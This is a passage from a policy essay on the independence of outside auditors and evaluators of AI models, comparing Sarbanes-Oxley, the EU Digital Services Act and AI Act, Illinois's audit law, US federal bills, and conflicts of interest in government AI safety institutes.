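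The evidence is weakest for the ban on other services, which may have done more to make auditors look independent than to make them independent. In 2004 William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that had corrected their published accounts with similar companies that hadn't. They found no consistent link between corrections and what the companies had paid their auditors for financial systems or internal audits, two of the services Congress had banned. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax advice corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditors knew the business better.

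Rotation has better support. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied audits in China, where they could see the corrections auditors demanded before a company published its accounts. Auditors demanded more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A partner who knows a successor will soon read the files seems to take more care.

There is also some evidence for the hiring gap. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams reported in 2004 that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director used more aggressive accounting than other companies.

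The most useful finding for AI is about inspectors' legal access. Sarbanes-Oxley also created the American audit oversight board, which could inspect only some foreign auditors of American-listed companies because some countries refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that the auditors the board could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and warned more often that a client might go out of business. The two groups of countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat on surprise rechecks.

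The new rules also drove firms out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies in the years after the Act, and that these tended to be the weaker ones. Auditing had enough other firms to manage without them, but AI has so few specialist evaluators that losing even three or four would matter.

### The first audits of online platforms

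The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The same firm may audit a platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. Platforms still choose the auditor, but they must open their data and premises to it and may not hamper or unduly influence its work.

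Large accountancy and consulting firms wrote most of the first reports, which came out in late 2024. A single failed duty can trigger a negative overall opinion, and many platforms received one, so auditors were willing to criticise the clients paying them.

The reports were weaker on the hardest questions. Nobody had agreed how much a platform must do to reduce, for example, the risk it poses to elections, and auditors relied heavily on benchmarks the platforms supplied. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties the European Commission was already investigating, often the ones the public cared about most. Most AI safety standards are still vague, and an independent auditor can't compensate for that.

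### The Commission's power to test models

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose AI models itself. *Article 92* of the AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows a test when documents alone don't settle whether a developer is obeying the law, or when the Commission wants to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed procedure.

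If the Commission suspects a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it first issues a decision that lists the access it needs and sets a deadline. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code or everything the developer's employees can see. It can also order the developer to switch off any logs that would record what the testers do. METR's team at Anthropic, by contrast, works on equipment that Anthropic supplied.

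The Commission may run the test itself or appoint outside experts. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law.

The rules on experts' own conflicts are looser. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint an expert who has these ties.

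Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed out that the EU's medicines agency checks experts' interests over the past three years and its food safety authority over the past five. He also wanted experts to declare their interests and the Commission to dismiss those who lose their independence. The final rules require declarations, which must cover close family, and allow dismissal, but they omit his proposed 12-month ban on experts joining an AI company after an evaluation.

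Although Uuk works for a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, he proposed that people coming straight from AI companies should face no restrictions over those past ties until August 2028. He argued that Europe has too few qualified evaluators to turn them away. After that date, a conflicting tie to any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. The initial exemption is a sensible way to begin, though an engineer who still owned shares in a former employer would need to sell them first.

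The Commission may also draw experts from a scientific panel of up to 60 people, which advises it and can alert it to dangerous models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI developer, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year terms. Their declarations of interest are public. The rules set no waiting period before or after a term, so a member could negotiate a job with a developer while serving and start the day after leaving, although the member should declare the talks.

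These powers are only four months old, so nobody knows how firmly the Commission will use them. Uuk also complained that the draft didn't require evaluation results to be published. The final articles on evaluations don't require it either, and a test that nobody outside the Commission hears about will do little to reassure the public.

### Evaluators that European rules let companies choose

Developers still arrange most outside testing in Europe themselves. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to using independent external evaluators for models that pose the most serious risks. Signing is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to do it. Regulators will presume that a company following the code is obeying the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

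The code defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. Companies may not store or analyse what evaluators type into a model, or what the model returns, without the evaluators' permission. They should also give evaluators enough time, and the code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. METR had ten for its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

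A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe. It can also do so if it searches early for evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exemption is easy to abuse. A company could offer such poor terms that no good evaluator applied, and then truthfully report that it had found nobody. A stricter definition of independence would make this easier by shrinking the pool of qualified evaluators. The Commission could reduce the problem by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and asking a company why it turned each one down.

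The European Commission has started work on something close to this. In July 2026 its AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The experts asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) had invited people with experience of running model evaluations, so some of the experts may have been commenting on how the AI Office would score their own employers. That was hard to avoid in so small a field, but it is a good reason to ask a few outsiders, such as audit regulators, to review the final criteria.

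### Illinois and the federal bills

Illinois has the first American law that requires outside audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the requirement to Europe's platform audits.

In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, require rotation or a hiring gap, or expressly ban the auditor from selling other services. It does require the auditor's report to list any conflicts of interest among its staff and how the auditor manages them.

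Without a definition of "financial interest," it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic. It probably could if the term means owning shares, but it could not if the term includes profits from helping other businesses use Claude. Illinois could settle the question by copying the wording of American rules for financial auditors, which bar an audit firm from almost any direct business relationship with a client.

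The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid note-taking or require that the documents be read on the developer's premises. The public and the state government get a redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, so in this respect Illinois has given its own officials less access than Anthropic gave METR.

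The audit also mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and the Act's reporting rules, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. A developer that breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of turnover, while the maximum European fine would be $300 million.

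Latham & Watkins expect the law to leave developers with few auditors to choose from at first, because accountants often lack knowledge of AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience.

Congress is considering three serious AI safety bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release. But most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. Their independence in practice will depend heavily on who hires and pays them.

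Meanwhile, the White House has asked companies to act voluntarily. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They agreed on 3 December, so they have slightly less time to hire auditors than the European code suggests for a public search alone. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as "nonbinding".

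In September, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in urging the Senate by letter to make audits mandatory. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Who chooses the assessor | Limits on the assessor's ties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Independent directors of the company | Nine banned services, partner rotation, one-year hiring gap | In force since 2002 |
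| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform | No related services for a year before or after; ten-year limit | Yearly audits under way |
| Commission's tests of AI models | The Commission | Declaration of interests; Commission weighs ties from at least the past year | In force since August |
| EU code of practice | The developer | No financial, operational or management dependence | Voluntary, with two exemptions |
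| Illinois audit law | The developer | No financial interest either way; no pay tied to results | Audits start in 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | General rules for federal officials | Discussion draft |

Only the Commission's tests and the SAFE AI Act take the choice of assessor away from the company, as random assignment did in Gujarat. Sarbanes-Oxley comes closest among the others because it keeps managers from choosing the auditor. An AI developer could adopt that rule now by having independent board members hire its evaluators.

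### What a stronger audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter independence rules than Illinois adopted. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between audit and industry in either direction. Every audit would use standard terms, so a company couldn't shop around for an auditor willing to accept less access or a narrower scope. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess.

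Even if every contract were identical, a company could still shop for a lenient auditor. The paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American audit oversight board. It could strip bad auditors of accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Its inspections would add the rechecks that AI evaluation lacks. Funding it through a levy, as the audit board is funded, would be safer than charging fees to the auditors it inspects.

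The paper's four assurance levels show how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the first level, which the paper considers the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about one system. At the second, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine its practices as a whole. The paper recommends that audits of the most advanced developers reach the second level soon. The third level isn't yet feasible, and neither is the fourth, which would withstand deliberate deception.

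A high level wouldn't make an auditor independent. Accenture, for example, might get enough access at Anthropic to reach the second level, but its business would still depend partly on Claude. Readers would need to know both the level and the auditor's ties to the company.

The paper also proposes that findings expire when the facts behind them change, because a company may alter a model within days of an audit. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois could be out of date for most of the year. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report.

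Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce were among the contributors to the paper, and these organizations would probably get more work if governments required audits. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and several would restrict evaluators. But governments should hear from people outside the field before deciding how much auditing to require.

### Governments that promote what they test

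A public body can be free of company money and still have reasons to go easy on companies. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and make it safe. By the early 1970s, critics accused it of playing down its own experts' doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Research and promotion went to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

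The split removed the conflicting duties but didn't immediately change how staff thought. Many of the new regulator's staff came from the old commission. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator. The regulator's delay over the cracks at Davis-Besse came more than 25 years after the split.

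Japan went further after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Its nuclear safety agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and staff moved between the two. The government set up a new regulator in 2012 and adopted a rule that, in principle, the regulator's staff could not return to ministries that promote nuclear energy. Such a rule restricts moves to those ministries much as a cooling-off period restricts moves to industry.

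AI safety institutes have conflicting duties of their own. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business and runs a programme to promote exports of American AI. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in 2024 that safe innovation was the department's goal (transcript in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). She saw no contradiction between safety and innovation because, she said, safety builds trust and people adopt technology they trust.

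The Trump administration made the institute's promotional role explicit when it renamed the institute in June 2025. The institute was to be the industry's main contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An agency with those duties will find it awkward to publish a finding that a foreign regulator could use against an American company.

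Kelly's argument holds as long as honest testing helps the industry. Over ten years it probably does, since a disaster would hurt every developer. But the conflict arises in the short term, when a bad result for a particular model would delay its launch and please a foreign competitor.

The three bills in Congress would all put their new regulator in the Commerce Department. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead make developers submit their models to the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional work and now works with AI companies on a programme to speed up scientific research. Lawmakers who want to follow the example of 1974 would need to create a separate agency, which would take time and would lack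 the close contact with government scientists that helps the current institute.

Britain's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also leads the government's efforts to attract AI investment. In February 2025, the government renamed the institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic on using Claude in public services. An agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 covered investment in data centres, the use of OpenAI's models in government, and sharing technical information with the institute. No sign has emerged that either agreement led the institute to soften a test. Still, the institute's staff know that a minister who has just announced a partnership won't want to read that the partner's model is dangerous.

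The Commission has a similar problem because its AI Office both enforces the AI Act and supports the European AI industry. The most advanced developers are mostly American, so the Commission may have less reason to protect them than the US government does, but it could be tempted to treat a European developer more gently.

Governments could separate the two roles without creating a new agency. One department could sign purchasing and investment deals while another kept the testing agreement, which would have its own budget and no clause ending it if a deal failed. A company angry about a test would then have less to bargain with.

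### Consent, pressure and political control

The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it test their models before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls the government's new interest in such tests a sharp reversal of its earlier hands-off policy. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the White House had told Congress not to create any new body to make rules for AI, and a draft bill that would strengthen the institute followed less than three months later.

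These agreements are formally voluntary, but companies know the government can hurt them in other ways. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's model Fable because of a security vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI took no position on whether this was wise, but objected that officials had improvised with powers never meant for AI and had given the company no due process. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licences as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

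Informal pressure of this kind may get an institute more access than a weak law would, but it depends on the mood of whoever is in office. Officials may spare a company they favour from a hard test, or impose one on a company because it is in a dispute with the White House. Developers may also hesitate to show the institute a weakness if its parent department could respond with a sudden export ban. A statute that listed the grounds for a test and gave the company a right of appeal would protect both honest companies and the institute's credibility.

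Politicians can also influence an institute through its leaders. After the reported ousting of Collin Burns from the American institute, a director would probably think of him before publishing a finding that would embarrass the White House.

Ministers can also change what an institute studies. When the British government renamed its institute, it announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elected ministers are entitled to set priorities, and there were good arguments for concentrating on the most serious risks. But because the institute is part of a government department, ministers could just as quickly drop a subject that a favoured company found inconvenient.

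Governments' own conflicts of interest can also affect how the public hears about a result. In September 2025 the American institute reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the report as proof that "American AI dominates". The tests may have been sound, but an institute that publicly compares foreign models with American ones, under a secretary whose job is to promote the American ones, will struggle to convince foreign readers.

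A fixed term gives a director only limited protection. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, but President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. Two months earlier, he had dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress designed to be independent.

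The president could punish the official but couldn't stop the employment figures from being released, because the bureau fixes its publication dates long in advance. AI safety institutes have no such timetable. They could commit to publishing at least a summary of every pre-release test within, say, 30 days of a model's launch, and to publicly disclosing any request from a minister or company for a delay.

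Institutes could also test models together, as the British and American institutes did in late 2024 with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If one government wanted to suppress the result of a joint test, staff in another country would still have it. They might keep quiet too, since both governments want the companies' investment, but a politician would find it harder to silence two institutes than one.
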